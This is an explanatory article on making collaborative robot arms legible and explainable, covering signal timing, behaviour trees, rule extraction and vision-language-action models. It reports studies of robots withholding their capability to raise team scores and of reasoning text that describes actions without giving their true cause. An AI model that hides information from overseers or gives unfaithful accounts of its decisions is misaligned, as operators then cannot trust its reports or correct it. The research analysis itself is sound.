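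For the panel, the best signal changes during the job. When the worker stands back to wait for brackets, a projected path can show which part of the bench to keep clear. During the lift, the worker is more likely to notice a vibration or tone, but vibration can't convey a route around a pillar. The arm could show the route before the lift and use vibration only to mark the start of each stage.

The preview should show at least how far the arm will travel in the second or so that the worker needs to respond, which is 25 cm for an arm moving at 250 mm/s. A longer preview gives the worker more time to plan, but it also puts more on the display and includes later movements that are more likely to change.

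### Choosing the moment

A correct signal can still disrupt work if it arrives while the worker is concentrating on something else. In *The relevance of signal timing in human-robot collaborative manipulation*, Cini, Banfi and colleagues (2021) varied when a robot cued people as they moved objects from one place to another. Badly timed cues led to more errors, made people's arm movements slower and less smooth, and shifted their gaze away from the task.

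According to the trade site Rocking Robots, the cue interfered when it came as people were about to pick up an object. Cini and colleagues found that the interference shrank until it disappeared when the robot gave the same cue shortly after the pick-up. This is probably because reaching for and grasping an object takes attention, and people have some to spare once they are holding it.

For the panel, this suggests the arm should announce its next move just after the worker has a firm grip, not while their fingers are closing on the edge. The robot would need to detect the grip, perhaps by sensing when the force at its wrist settles. Driving a screw probably calls for similar care, although the experiment covered only picking up and placing objects.

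A signal has to come before the movement it announces, so delaying the signal means delaying the movement too. If the arm is about to switch roles while the worker is still adjusting their grip, it should delay both the signal and the switch. Warnings, however, should be immediate even if they interrupt the worker, for example when the panel is about to hit a colleague. If a plant uses the same tone for "next step" and "danger", workers can't tell from the tone whether a signal is urgent.

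### When the displayed path goes out of date

A display shows the plan the robot had when it drew the image, but an adaptive robot may have changed its plan since then. If its policy runs every 300 milliseconds, the robot can replace its path three times during the second a worker needs to respond. At 30 milliseconds, it can do so more than 30 times. The worker may then reach into space that the display showed as free just as the arm turns towards it.

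Optimizing a whole path for legibility runs into the same difficulty. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) argues that methods which plan the path in advance don't work when a person's input is unpredictable and the robot has to respond immediately. It proposes to score each action separately, for robots that help a person steer towards a goal:

score = log P(a | inferred goal) − log P(a | most confusable other goal).

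Here a is the robot's next action, and each probability is how likely a person pursuing that goal would be to take that action. If a movement to the right has a probability of 0.6 for the right-hand bin and 0.2 for the left, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A negative score means the action looks more like a move towards another goal.

The inferred goal is the robot's guess about what the person wants, and it may be wrong. Legible movement still helps in that case, because the person can see the arm heading for the wrong bin and push back before it has gone far. They would notice the mistake later if the arm moved between the two bins.

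Engineers can also make learned motion legible. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same time-weighted score for diffusion models, neural networks that generate a movement by gradually removing noise. But if a policy generates only the next fraction of a second of motion, it provides no path beyond that to display. A longer preview would have to come from the task planner or from a forecast of the policy's behaviour, and a forecast can be wrong even if the display shows it accurately.

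One remedy is to keep the robot from changing the part of its path that a worker may already be acting on. A projector could draw the next 25 cm as a solid line and the rest as a faint one. Along the solid part, the arm may slow down or stop but not turn aside. This makes the display reliable for about a second, but the arm would have to brake for something that suddenly appears instead of steering around it. Near a person, braking along a path they have seen seems preferable to an unannounced swerve.

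When a robot and a worker carry a panel together, a band would show the expected path better than a fixed line, because the worker has to be able to push the panel off the line. Lagomarsino and colleagues describe a controller that keeps the arm inside a tube around its expected path, with a radius that depends on the operator's expertise. They present the tube as a way to keep motion predictable, but a display could also show it. The display would then stay accurate during small corrections, and the robot would redraw it only when the worker pushes the panel outside the tube.

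Practice can make up for some of these limits, because people learn how a particular robot tends to move. Dragan and Srinivasa cite preliminary results in which this familiarity helped with one fairly natural kind of motion but much less with less natural kinds. After a policy update, the display will show the new path correctly, but someone who has stopped looking at it will still expect the old one.

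### When withholding information raises the score

In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) challenge the assumption that a robot should always reveal itself to its partner. They model collaboration as a Bayesian game in which a person and a robot share a reward, but the person is unsure of the robot's "type". A type is hidden information that affects what the robot can or will do and stays fixed during the interaction. In their experiments, the type was the robot's level of capability, either "capable" or "confused".

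The person starts with a belief b(θ) about the type θ and updates it after each robot action a in state s:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(a | s, θ).

A robot is opaque if the person ends up with the same belief whichever type they worked with. It is fully opaque if this holds whatever the person does. It is rationally opaque if it holds for a person who always acts to maximize the expected reward, although an odd move by the person might expose the type. To find the best behaviour, Sagheb and colleagues choose one action for the person and one for each type of robot, so that together they maximize

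V(s, b) = r(s) + max Σ b(θ) · V(next state and belief if the type is θ).

V is the total expected reward from this point on, and r(s) is the reward in the current state. In this formula, information has value only if it leads to better actions before the game ends.

In the simplest example, a person and a robot move together along a line from 0 to 2. The team earns 1 point for finishing at a near block at 0, or 2 points for finishing at a far block at 2. The team starts at 0.6 and has five steps. In each step, the person can move the team by 0.2 either way or not at all. A capable robot can add or subtract 0.1, while a confused one can only subtract 0.1. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable. In the best solution, both types of robot always move towards the near block, so the person never finds out which type they have.

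The example seems to depend on slow learning. If the person could recognize the robot's type from a single move, they could step towards the far block once, continue if the robot helped, and turn back if it didn't, with enough steps left to reach the near block. The expected reward would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, more than the 1 point for going straight to the near block. In Sagheb and colleagues' simulations, opacity was likewise optimal from more starting points when the interaction was short or the simulated person learned slowly. In very short interactions, opacity was sometimes best even when the simulated person learned as fast as possible.

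They then tested 43 people in two studies. In the first, 30 people shared control of a simulated car online for three steps at a time. The opaque partner led to higher scores overall and in passing and turning, but the difference in parking was not significant.

In the second study, 13 people each built eight six-block towers, taking turns with a robot arm. The capable robot could pick up any block, and the confused one only the smaller ones. The person chose first in each round, so they had to guess what the robot would add. After each tower, they said whether they thought the robot was capable or confused. They were right 75% of the time with the transparent robot but only 48% with the opaque one, which is close to chance. However, they scored higher with the opaque robot. Neither study found a clear preference between the transparent and opaque robots.

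The scoring helps explain this. The team gained 0.5 points if both picked the same block and lost 0.5 if they didn't, while a taller block added only 0.1, so matching the robot's choice mattered ten times as much as height. The opaque robot hid its capability by picking the same block whatever its type, and Sagheb and colleagues suggest that this consistency made its next action easier to anticipate. The transparent robot's calculations also included a bonus for actions that revealed its type, so it was built to give up some of the team's reward to provide information that people had little time to use.

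The result is a good argument against exaggerated movements in a brief task where a simple, consistent routine works for every robot. But a worker who lifts panels with the same arm all week is in a long interaction, where transparency did better in the simulations. A label on the arm or a short briefing could also convey the robot's capability in place of gestures and would take no time during the lift, but the experiments did not include that option.

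The studies also didn't test intervention. Participants chose their own blocks or steering commands, but they had no stop button, couldn't overrule the robot's choice and didn't have to detect a fault. The tasks were designed to give both partners the same goal, and the worst result was a low score. An operator may need information that doesn't improve the average lift, because it determines what they should do when a lift goes wrong. For example, the worker can carry the panel without knowing that the gripper is too worn to hold it alone, but they need to know this before they let go to reach for the screwdriver.

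## Decision rules an operator can read and question

A projected path can show the worker where the arm will go next, but not why it has stopped. If the arm chooses its actions by written rules, the worker can look up the rule that stopped it, and someone with the authority can change that rule.

One readable form is the state machine, which lists the robot's modes, such as "carry" and "hold", and the events that switch it between them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learned state machine that people can easily interpret and modify. Larger state machines are harder to follow because each mode may need a switch to every other, so six modes can need up to 30 switches. A behaviour tree usually needs fewer connections because it arranges its steps in order of priority.

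### A behaviour tree for the panel

At regular intervals, perhaps ten times a second, the robot's software sends a signal called a tick through the behaviour tree from the top. Each node the tick reaches returns Success, Failure or Running. Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees*, describe the usual types of node:

- A Condition checks something and immediately returns Success or Failure.
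- An Action makes the robot do something and returns Running until it has finished.
- A Sequence ticks its children in order and goes on to the next only if the last one succeeded.
- A Fallback ticks its children in order and goes on to the next only if the last one failed.

This tree covers the panel job once both partners have lifted the panel:

- Sequence: fit the panel
  - Fallback: get the panel to the frame
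    - Condition: the panel is on the frame
    - Sequence: carry
      - Condition: both of the worker's hands are on the panel
      - Action: carry the panel to the frame
    - Action: stand still and support the load
  - Fallback: keep hold until release is safe
    - Sequence: ready to release
      - Condition: the camera detects two screws
      - Condition: the worker has asked for release
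    - Action: hold the panel against the frame
  - Action: open the gripper

In the earlier screw example, the worker asks the arm to let go while their forearm hides one of the two screws from its camera. Styrud and colleagues' simulation window colours each node by its status, and with those colours one tick would look like this:

| Node | Status | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| The panel is on the frame | Success | Green |
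| The camera detects two screws | Failure | Red |
| The worker has asked for release | Not ticked | Grey |
| Hold the panel against the frame | Running | Yellow |
| Open the gripper | Not ticked | Grey |

The yellow node shows what the arm is doing, and the red one shows why it hasn't let go. The worker has made their request, but its node is grey because the Sequence stopped at the missing screw before checking the request. The worker might conclude that the arm hadn't registered it. Swapping the order of the two conditions would turn the request green without changing what the arm does.

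A supervisor could also put the camera condition in a Fallback with a new condition, "the worker is holding down the override pedal". If the worker holds down the pedal, the camera condition still fails on the next tick, but the pedal condition succeeds and the gripper opens. Changing "two screws" to "one screw" would be quicker, but then the arm could release every later panel with only one screw in place. The pedal affects a single release, so the worker should be able to use it during the job. Changes to the tree can wait until the arm is at rest without a load.

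Each tick starts again from the top of the tree, so if the worker's forearm covers a screw while the gripper is opening, the arm goes back to holding the panel and may close the gripper on a finger. Such behaviour is hard to spot even in a tree this small, and an engineer has to test for it.

A wrong Success is more dangerous than a wrong Failure. *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) points out that a wrong Failure uses up at most the remaining retries, while a wrong Success lets the tree continue when a precondition isn't met. If the camera counted a glint as the second screw, the arm could release a panel held by only one screw. The paper's checks return Failure when the result is uncertain.

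Behaviour trees can also let an operator read how work is divided. In *Intelligent Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a tree divides parcel handling between an operator and a robot, and the robot takes over the lifting when the operator shows signs of fatigue or a risky posture. If a node for such a rule had been displayed, the worker in the bracket example could have seen that the fetching was reassigned because of a fatigue estimate.

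### Copying a learned controller into rules

A neural controller contains no such tree, but engineers can approximate its choices with a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the robot's situation and ends in an action. They record many situations x and the action a that the controller chose in each, then look for the tree T with the fewest mismatches:

mismatches = Σ 1[T(x) ≠ a],

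where 1[…] is 1 if the tree and the controller disagree and 0 if they agree. Fidelity is the share of new situations in which they agree.

Decision trees that copy a learned policy can be large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted trees to 100,000 recorded choices. Each tree contained about 1,800 questions, with at most 15 per decision. An operator could follow the questions behind one decision but could hardly check the whole tree. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) simplify such trees by trying small edits and rerunning the policy to measure how each edit affects performance and readability. This leaves an auditable record of the changes.

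*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) turned learned controllers into ordered lists of rules and measured their fidelity, or how often the rules chose the same action as the controller. At a fine enough resolution, fidelity rose above 95% for balancing a pole on a cart and for Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, but it levelled off near 78% for landing a simulated spacecraft. If a controller decides ten times a second, rules with 95% fidelity still make a different choice every two seconds on average, and rules with 78% fidelity do so about twice a second. The form of the rules also mattered, since on the pole task the list scored 76 to 79 points below two kinds of extracted decision tree and didn't beat them in any of 15 runs.

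In *Rule-Based Interpretable AI for Concurrent Collision Detection in Industrial Robot Manipulators*, Jafarian, Zare and colleagues (2026) applied rule extraction to a cobot arm's collision check, not its controller. They simulated 300,000 arm poses and trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict which poses would hit something. They then extracted 23 rules from the forest, such as "if joint 2 is below −90° and joint 3 is above 45°, the arm is in collision". The rules fit on one page, and each check takes about 4 microseconds.

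The forest separated colliding poses from safe ones almost perfectly, but only about 67% of the poses flagged by the rules were real collisions. About half of all the poses were collisions, so flagging every pose would have been right about 50% of the time. If the rules catch nearly every collision, they must also flag about half of the safe poses. The collisions they miss are mostly where clearances are small, and Jafarian and colleagues recommend confirming any planned path with a full physics check. The rules also assume a fixed cell, so they can't protect a worker who moves around in it.

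An extracted tree can replace the controller or run beside it to explain its choices. If the tree replaces the controller, its explanations are faithful to the robot's choices, but the robot may perform worse. Running the tree beside the controller preserves performance, but the explanations can be false.

In an older test, *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues) used a decision tree in this second way to explain what unmanned boats were doing. The tree identified the boat's behaviour correctly about 90% of the time in simulation and 99% in a river trial, which covered only five of the six behaviours. But one of the four explanations the paper presents from a single mission was false, because the tree relied on a misleading progress signal when the boat had already started its survey.

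### Readable choices between unreadable skills

The main objection to readable rules is that they can't express skilled contact. To slide the panel into the frame, the arm has to adjust its force continuously to friction, tilt and the worker's push. A decision tree that picks from a few fixed actions would move the arm in jerks, and one with enough branches to move it smoothly would be too large to read.

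*ORCAID* (2026) extracted rules from controllers with continuous actions, such as how hard to push. Ordinary decision trees performed far worse than its "oblique" rules, which can test several quantities at once, for example a weighted sum of force and speed. But a worker would find such a sum harder to interpret than a single limit. For some contact behaviour, an engineer can instead read the stiffness and damping in an impedance law and work out how the arm will respond to a push. A neural network that has learned to insert a part has no such short description.

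The usual reply is that only the choice between skills has to be readable. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) defines a behaviour tree as a controller paired with a rule that returns Running, Success or Failure. The controller may be a neural network. In the panel tree, "carry the panel to the frame" could be a learned skill, while the conditions for starting it and for releasing the panel are still written in plain words.

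*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that works this way. A vision-language model labelled camera images with simple statements, such as "bread inside microwave", and a smaller network learned to score each statement from 0 to 1. A decision tree uses the scores to choose the next skill, which a separate policy carries out. The table shows how far, on average, each method got through a task before it first chose a wrong skill. Both methods also had information from the previous step.

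| Task | ConceptTree | Vision-language model choosing directly |
|---|---|---|
| Put away fruit and snacks | 95% | 43% |
| Heat and prepare bread | 85% | 68% |
| Serve iced cola and store milk | 95% | 20% |
| Brew coffee | 37% | 5% |

The comparison favors ConceptTree because it learned from recordings of these tasks, while the other model seems to have worked mainly from a task description. A comparison with a neural network trained on the same recordings would have better shown how much performance is lost by making decisions readable. The scores also measure only whether the model chose the right skill, not whether the robot carried it out successfully.

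Wen and colleagues also corrected a mistake by hand. The bread was already in the microwave, but the statement saying so scored only 0.555. The decision tree required more than 0.578, so it chose to open the door. When they set the score to 1, the tree correctly chose to close the door. The error is easy to read, but correcting the score fixes only that decision. A similar image could score too low again unless someone changes the threshold or retrains the network.

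The reply to the objection is weaker when the danger lies within a single skill. During the final alignment, the tree would show "carry the panel to the frame: Running" whether the arm was easing the panel into place or pressing it onto the worker's fingers. An engineer could split the skill into approaching, touching and sliding, with a force limit for each. The worker would then see which stage the arm had reached, but not why it pushed left instead of right.

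A readable choice doesn't make a skill reliable either. *From Dialogue to Execution* estimates that its robot would complete a whole task 34% of the time, mainly because it had to insert two strawberries and each attempt succeeded only 30% of the time. Three attempts raise the chance of inserting one strawberry to 66%, but the chance of inserting both is 43%. The tree can show which node failed, but someone then has to improve that skill.

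### Asking why, why not and what if

A worker in front of a stopped arm may find asking a question easier than reading a tree. In 2017, Hayes and Shah published work on automatically explaining a robot controller's policy to make it more transparent. That year, Chakraborti and colleagues described explaining a plan as "model reconciliation". Gebellí and colleagues summarize the general idea as reducing the mismatch between the robot's model and its estimate of the person's model. In the screw example, the mismatch is the second screw, so the arm has to mention only that.

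Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration*, argue that earlier question-and-answer methods mostly suit plans with fixed reasoning steps, whereas a robot near people has to check its safety limits continuously. Their system bases its answers on a record of those checks. At each moment t, it describes the situation as a safety state:

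S_t = ⟨H_t, R_t, E_t, P⟩.

H_t covers the person's position, movement and role. R_t covers the robot's pose, speed and load, E_t the surroundings, and P the safety limits. The system then lists the active constraints C_t, meaning the conditions that currently restrict the robot. If there are none, the robot carries on with its task. If there are several, a fixed order of priority decides which behaviour u_t it selects. The system stores all this as a decision trace:

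D_t = {S_t, u_t, C_t}.

In Xu and colleagues' example, a robot is carrying a steel beam across a construction site when a forklift blocks its view. The robot's visibility confidence drops to 0.52, below the minimum of 0.60, and it slows down.

| Question | How the system finds the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you slow down? | It looks up the active constraint in the trace | Visibility confidence was 0.52, and the minimum is 0.60 |
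| Why didn't you carry on as before? | It checks which limit that would break | Carrying on requires a confidence of at least 0.60 |
| What if the forklift moves? | It changes the state, keeps the limits and repeats the check | At 0.65 this constraint would no longer apply; at 0.58 it still would |

Xu and colleagues give only the first answer for these numbers, and the other two follow from their method. A worker can ask about a different situation but not a different limit, so asking "What if you accepted 0.50?" can't make the robot speed up. An answer doesn't count as permission, because the controller checks the actual situation again before it acts.

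The accuracy of a "what if" answer depends on how accurately the system predicts the imagined state. If the worker asks about stepping back half a metre, the system can calculate the new distance but can only estimate how well the camera would see them there. The trace also can't show whether the confidence value of 0.52 was right. A dirty lens could lower the confidence just as a forklift does, and an answer that attributed the drop to the forklift would then be wrong even though it cited the correct limit.

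The published example has inconsistencies that matter for safety. In the text, the robot slows down at 0.52, but in the list of rules, it pauses when visibility is too low. In another exchange, the robot offers to follow the worker if they stay within one metre, although elsewhere Xu and colleagues use 1.5 metres as an example of the distance at which it must stop. If that limit also applies here, the robot's "what if" answer proposes breaking it. The manual-follow mode may have its own limit, but then the rules should include it.

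Xu and colleagues haven't evaluated this rule-based simulation with users. It shows how to connect answers to the safety rules, but not whether workers would understand the answers or act on them correctly. The method would suit an arm that is already stationary, since an answer during a lift would come too late.

### Whether explanations help the team

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that tested explanations in the computer game Minecraft. In the first, 48 people watched a person and a simulated robot work together and answered questions about the pair every two minutes. Some of the time, they also saw a short status text or the robot's decision tree. Both explanations helped them understand the robot's decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions of its behaviour compared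 with no explanation.

In the second experiment, 30 people built a house with the robot, which gathered materials and made some of the parts. The researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished sooner with the status text than with no explanation or with the tree. Experts took longer with explanations, probably because reading them took attention away from building. Participants still rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations. The groups were small, and the researchers made the split after seeing the build times, so the difference between experts and novices needs confirmation.

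Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested what happens when people can edit the tree. Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played a cooking game with a simulated partner, four rounds in each of two kitchens. Between rounds, one group could edit the partner's tree, and another could only look at it. A third group played with the same tree but never saw it. The fourth group's partner retrained its own tree, and the fifth group's partner was controlled by a neural network.

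Looking at the tree gave no measurable benefit over not seeing it, which fits the earlier finding that the tree didn't speed up novices. The 2024 study found no clear harm either, perhaps because people read the tree between rounds instead of during play. People who edited the tree scored higher than those who only looked at it in the kitchen where cooperation was optional, but not in the one where it was required. In the optional kitchen, people who already knew about decision trees improved more. Skill with trees therefore seems to make an explanation easier to use, while skill at the task can make it unnecessary.

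The neural network beat all four tree groups in the kitchen that required cooperation, but rules may still be able to express good teamwork. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, two simulated partners following a simple handwritten strategy scored 408, while the network scored 295 and the learned tree scored 171 with their own simulated partners. The difficulty there seems to be more in learning good rules than in expressing them.

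Gebellí and colleagues cite a review in which explainability was almost always associated with more trust, more robust interaction and a better understanding of the robot. The slower experts' opinions are consistent with this, since they also thought highly of the robot with the tree. Gebellí and colleagues add that transparency may not increase trust, and may even reduce it, if the robot performs too poorly.

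Explanations of failures are harder to judge. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2023), a robot explained each failure and asked for help, but the paper analyses how the 68 participants took objects from the robot, not whether the explanations helped. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) tested failures without explanations. People watched videos of a robot picking and placing objects, then bet on either the robot or a coin toss. A success straight after a failure had the same effect on their confidence as a success with no failure before it. A successful retry may therefore restore confidence even if nobody knows what went wrong, which is a problem if the fault is still there.

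Styrud and colleagues' 2026 study supports the 2024 finding that editing can help, but also shows how hard it is. Sixty people, mostly engineering or computer science students and software developers, had 15 minutes per task to build and edit behaviour trees for a simulated robot. Scores ran from 0, for a tree that failed at once, to 100, for the best result any participant achieved. People averaged 30 points working by hand and 91 with an AI assistant that suggested and improved trees. They also did better with the assistant than the assistant did alone. Since even people with this background struggled by hand, a plant that lets its workers edit trees should give them similar help and a simulation for testing each change before it is used on the arm.

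## Reading and changing what a learned policy will do

A supervisor can find the condition "the camera detects two screws" in a behaviour tree and edit it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) that had learned the same job from demonstrations would contain no such line. Some researchers therefore train the model to write out its reasoning before it moves, so that a person can read the text and correct it. Others measure and adjust the numbers inside the network.

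### From camera images to movements

Suppose a VLA controls the panel arm, and the worker has given it the instruction "hold the panel against the frame". The model goes through four steps:

1. An image encoder turns each camera picture into lists of numbers, and another component does the same for the words. Many models add the arm's own position.
2. A vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the internet, passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from the lists and passes new ones to the next layer. The numbers in them are the model's activations.
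3. An output stage turns the activations into actions. An action often consists of seven numbers: three for how far the gripper moves, three for how it turns and one for opening or closing it.
4. The arm carries out a short block of actions, which engineers call a chunk. The cameras then take new pictures and the cycle starts again.

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) distinguish two designs for the output stage. In one, the model produces actions one symbol at a time, as a language model produces words, with some symbols standing for movements. In the other, a smaller network, the action expert, turns random numbers into a whole chunk of actions in several steps.

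Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe how engineers train an action expert. They take a demonstrated chunk x₁ and a random chunk x₀ and mix them:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁,

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The network learns to predict the difference x₁ − x₀ from the mixture, the images and the instruction. Say one number in the demonstration is a forward movement of 12 mm, and the random value is −8 mm. The difference is 20 mm, so a well-trained network that starts at −8 and adds a tenth of the difference in each of ten steps arrives at 12. From another random start it may arrive at a different movement, so the same scene doesn't always lead to the same action.

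No part of this process corresponds to a rule about screws. If people in the demonstrations always released the panel after the second screw, the model may have learned to wait for two screws, or it may equally have learned to let go when the worker's hand moves away. Either behavior would be spread across the model's parameters. π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, has about 3.3 billion of them.

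Wulff and Cangelosi add that neither π0.5 nor GR00T N1.7, a similar model from NVIDIA, has a separate component that links words to objects. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) reports traces of the movement symbols in every layer of two other VLAs. An engineer therefore can't neatly separate the layers that interpret the task from those that control the arm.

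### Reasoning written before acting

A reasoning VLA generates a short text, then uses it as part of the input for generating actions. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one from ordinary demonstrations. Google's Gemini model divided each video into steps and recorded when each step ended, and the researchers checked the results. Each segment then had a text with the full plan, the steps already done and the next step.

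The model learns to reproduce both the text and the movement:

loss = 0.5 · (error in the text) + 0.5 · (error in the actions).

It also learns two markers, one that starts a piece of text and one that starts a piece of movement. The markers let it write a new plan whenever a step is complete, not at fixed intervals. Training took about 20 hours on eight processors, compared with 6 hours for the same model without reasoning.

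Zawalski and colleagues, who introduced this kind of reasoning for robots, argued that a person could inspect the plan and correct it. When they tested this by rewriting the text once per attempt based on human feedback, success on their hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%, according to Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. For the panel, a supervisor might change "next: open the gripper" to "next: keep holding the panel" without changing any code.

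This only helps if the arm does what the text describes. A supervisor also needs to know whether the text gives the actual reason for a movement, because the text can describe a movement correctly and still give the wrong reason for it.

### When the plan is right and the movement is wrong

Wu and colleagues studied the first problem on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In one version of their model, the written plan was correct every time on familiar tasks, and most failures came from the movement. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the gripper reached for the cream cheese.

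Their remedy is to check the movement before the arm carries it out. Each time the model writes a new plan, it also generates ten candidate movements from different random starts. A simulator predicts how each would end, and GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, judges whether the predicted final image fits the plan. The robot carries out the first candidate that passes.

With this check, the robot succeeded on 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar steps, it outperformed earlier methods by up to 15%. The check helped most when the researchers changed the background and camera viewpoint, but the robot still succeeded only 45% of the time under those conditions. If none of the ten candidates is good, the check can't produce a better one.

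The check would be harder to use beside a person. Wu and colleagues predicted the outcomes with copies of the simulator they used for the test, so the predictions were unusually accurate. In a real workplace, the check would need a learned model of the scene, which for the panel job would also have to predict the worker's movements. To save time, the check gives GPT-4o only the first image of the task and the predicted last one. It could therefore approve a movement that pinches the worker's fingers on the way to the frame, as long as the panel ends up in the right place.

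With ten candidates, the process took 347 milliseconds, during which an arm moving at 250 mm/s travels almost 9 cm. This delay is acceptable between steps, when the arm can stand still, but too long for correcting contact.

### Changing the text to see whether the arm follows

Wu and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the match between plan and movement, not for whether the plan's text gives the movement's actual cause. A model might choose its movement from the camera image alone and still write text that matches it. One way to test this is to change only the text and see whether the movement changes.

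Trinh and colleagues did this with DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes new reasoning text before every chunk of ten actions. They used LIBERO-Goal, in which ten tasks share a single scene, so the image doesn't show which task to do. They first replaced the object in the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box", and the model wrote its reasoning about the wrong object. In another condition, they kept the wrong instruction but supplied the text the model would have written for the right one. Each condition had 600 attempts.

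| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Written from the right instruction | 97.3% |
| Wrong | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Written from the right instruction | 59.3% |

The right text recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success (95% confidence interval 32 to 64). Success improved on all ten tasks, by 10 to 87 points. The text therefore influences what this model does, and wrong text also misleads the policy.

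But the text isn't the only influence on the policy. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success would come within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but it stayed 38 points below. Part of that gap may come from the conflict between the two texts, or from the workaround needed to insert the new one. The experiment also had no condition with an empty text, so some of the recovery may come from removing the misleading text, whatever replaced it.

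This result has limited practical use for an operator. A computer supplied new, correct text before every chunk, based on the current image. A person can't type that fast, and because DeepThinkVLA rewrites its reasoning every ten actions, an edit would soon disappear unless the software preserved it. An operator who notices a wrong instruction would also do better to correct it than to edit the reasoning. Editing the reasoning makes more sense when the instruction is right but the model has misunderstood it, as in Zawalski and colleagues' test.

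### Why the results depend on the task and the model

Trinh and colleagues examined what language has to specify in each group of LIBERO tasks. In LIBERO-Goal, only the words determine the goal. In a second group, they specify which object to put in a basket, and in a third, which of two identical bowls to pick up. In the fourth, LIBERO-Long, the scene mostly reveals the task. In earlier measurements, changing the reasoning text had three to six times as much effect in LIBERO-Goal as in the other three groups.

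The same would apply in a factory. If a cell contains one panel and one frame, a VLA can do the job almost without using the text, so correcting the text may have little effect. If there are two bins of brackets, the text may determine which one the arm reaches into. A plant that tests editable reasoning only on the two-bin task will overestimate how well it works on the panel and frame.

Models also differ in which text they follow when their reasoning text and instruction conflict. Trinh and colleagues cite a study that paired reasoning text for one task with an instruction for another. GraspVLA did the task in the reasoning text in 94.2% of trials and the task in the instruction in none. DeepThinkVLA succeeded at the task in the reasoning text in only 59.3% of trials. An operator who makes the same edit on two robots could therefore get different results.

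### Reasons that help and reasons that are true

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) separates faithful reasoning, which gives the true cause of an action, from functional reasoning, which improves the action whether or not it gives the true cause. If lifts go better when the panel arm writes "the panel is tilting, so I will slow down", the text is functional even if something else made the arm slow down.

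Their formal test resembles Trinh and colleagues' experiment. Overwriting a step in the reasoning must change the action accordingly, and the camera image must influence the action only through the reasoning. By that standard, DeepThinkVLA is only partly faithful, because its instruction still affected the outcome.

Such tests are too laborious to run throughout training, so Foutter and colleagues use consistency as a substitute. They worked with driving models, which describe the scene, give a reason, choose a manoeuvre and then plan a path. Five checks R each score 1 if two parts fit together and 0 if they don't:

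consistency = R(scene, description) · R(description, reason) · R(reason, manoeuvre) · R(manoeuvre, path) · R(reason, path).

A single mismatch makes the product 0. If the checks are accurate, a faithful model always scores 1, but an unfaithful model can also score 1 by choosing its path directly from the image and writing a consistent account of it.

Before building their own model, the researchers compared 200 pairs of outputs from NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo, taken before and after further training. The later version often planned better paths even when its reasoning hadn't improved or had become worse. A manager therefore can't take good performance as evidence that the explanations are reliable.

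Foutter and colleagues then trained a second model to detect inconsistencies and rewarded their driving model for avoiding them. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4% of the driving model's outputs passed all five consistency checks, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only for accurate paths. The driving model's average path error was about 4% larger. Gemini both labelled the second model's training data and evaluated the final outputs, which may favour the new method.

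The models did much worse on hazards they hadn't encountered before. The researchers added fires, falling cyclists and similar dangers to 66 driving scenes. Their model both recognized the hazard and adjusted its path because of it in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for the latest Alpamayo. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes instead of three. The scenes were also recordings, so nothing in them reacted to the car. A robot arm might do better or worse, but operators most need explanations in unusual situations like these.

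### Reading a quantity from activations

The other approach doesn't depend on what the model writes. Engineers look in its activations for a quantity they care about, such as the gripper's height. The usual tool is a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

estimated height = W·x + b.

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, averaged over all the input lists, and W and b are numbers fitted to recordings in which the true height is known. In a toy model with two activations, let x = (2, 1), W = (3, 1) and b = 8. The probe gives 3·2 + 1·1 + 8 = 15 cm. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the calculation is the same.

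Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted such probes to four VLAs. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. For the gripper's position, R² was between 0.81 and 1.00. The probes were markedly worse at estimating the movement the model was about to make, especially with data from real robots.

An operator wants to know the arm's next movement more than its current position, which the joint sensors already provide. Several of the models also receive that position as input, so finding it in their activations isn't surprising. A probe may be more useful for something no sensor measures, such as which part of an object the gripper is going to grasp.

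### The first attempts to steer

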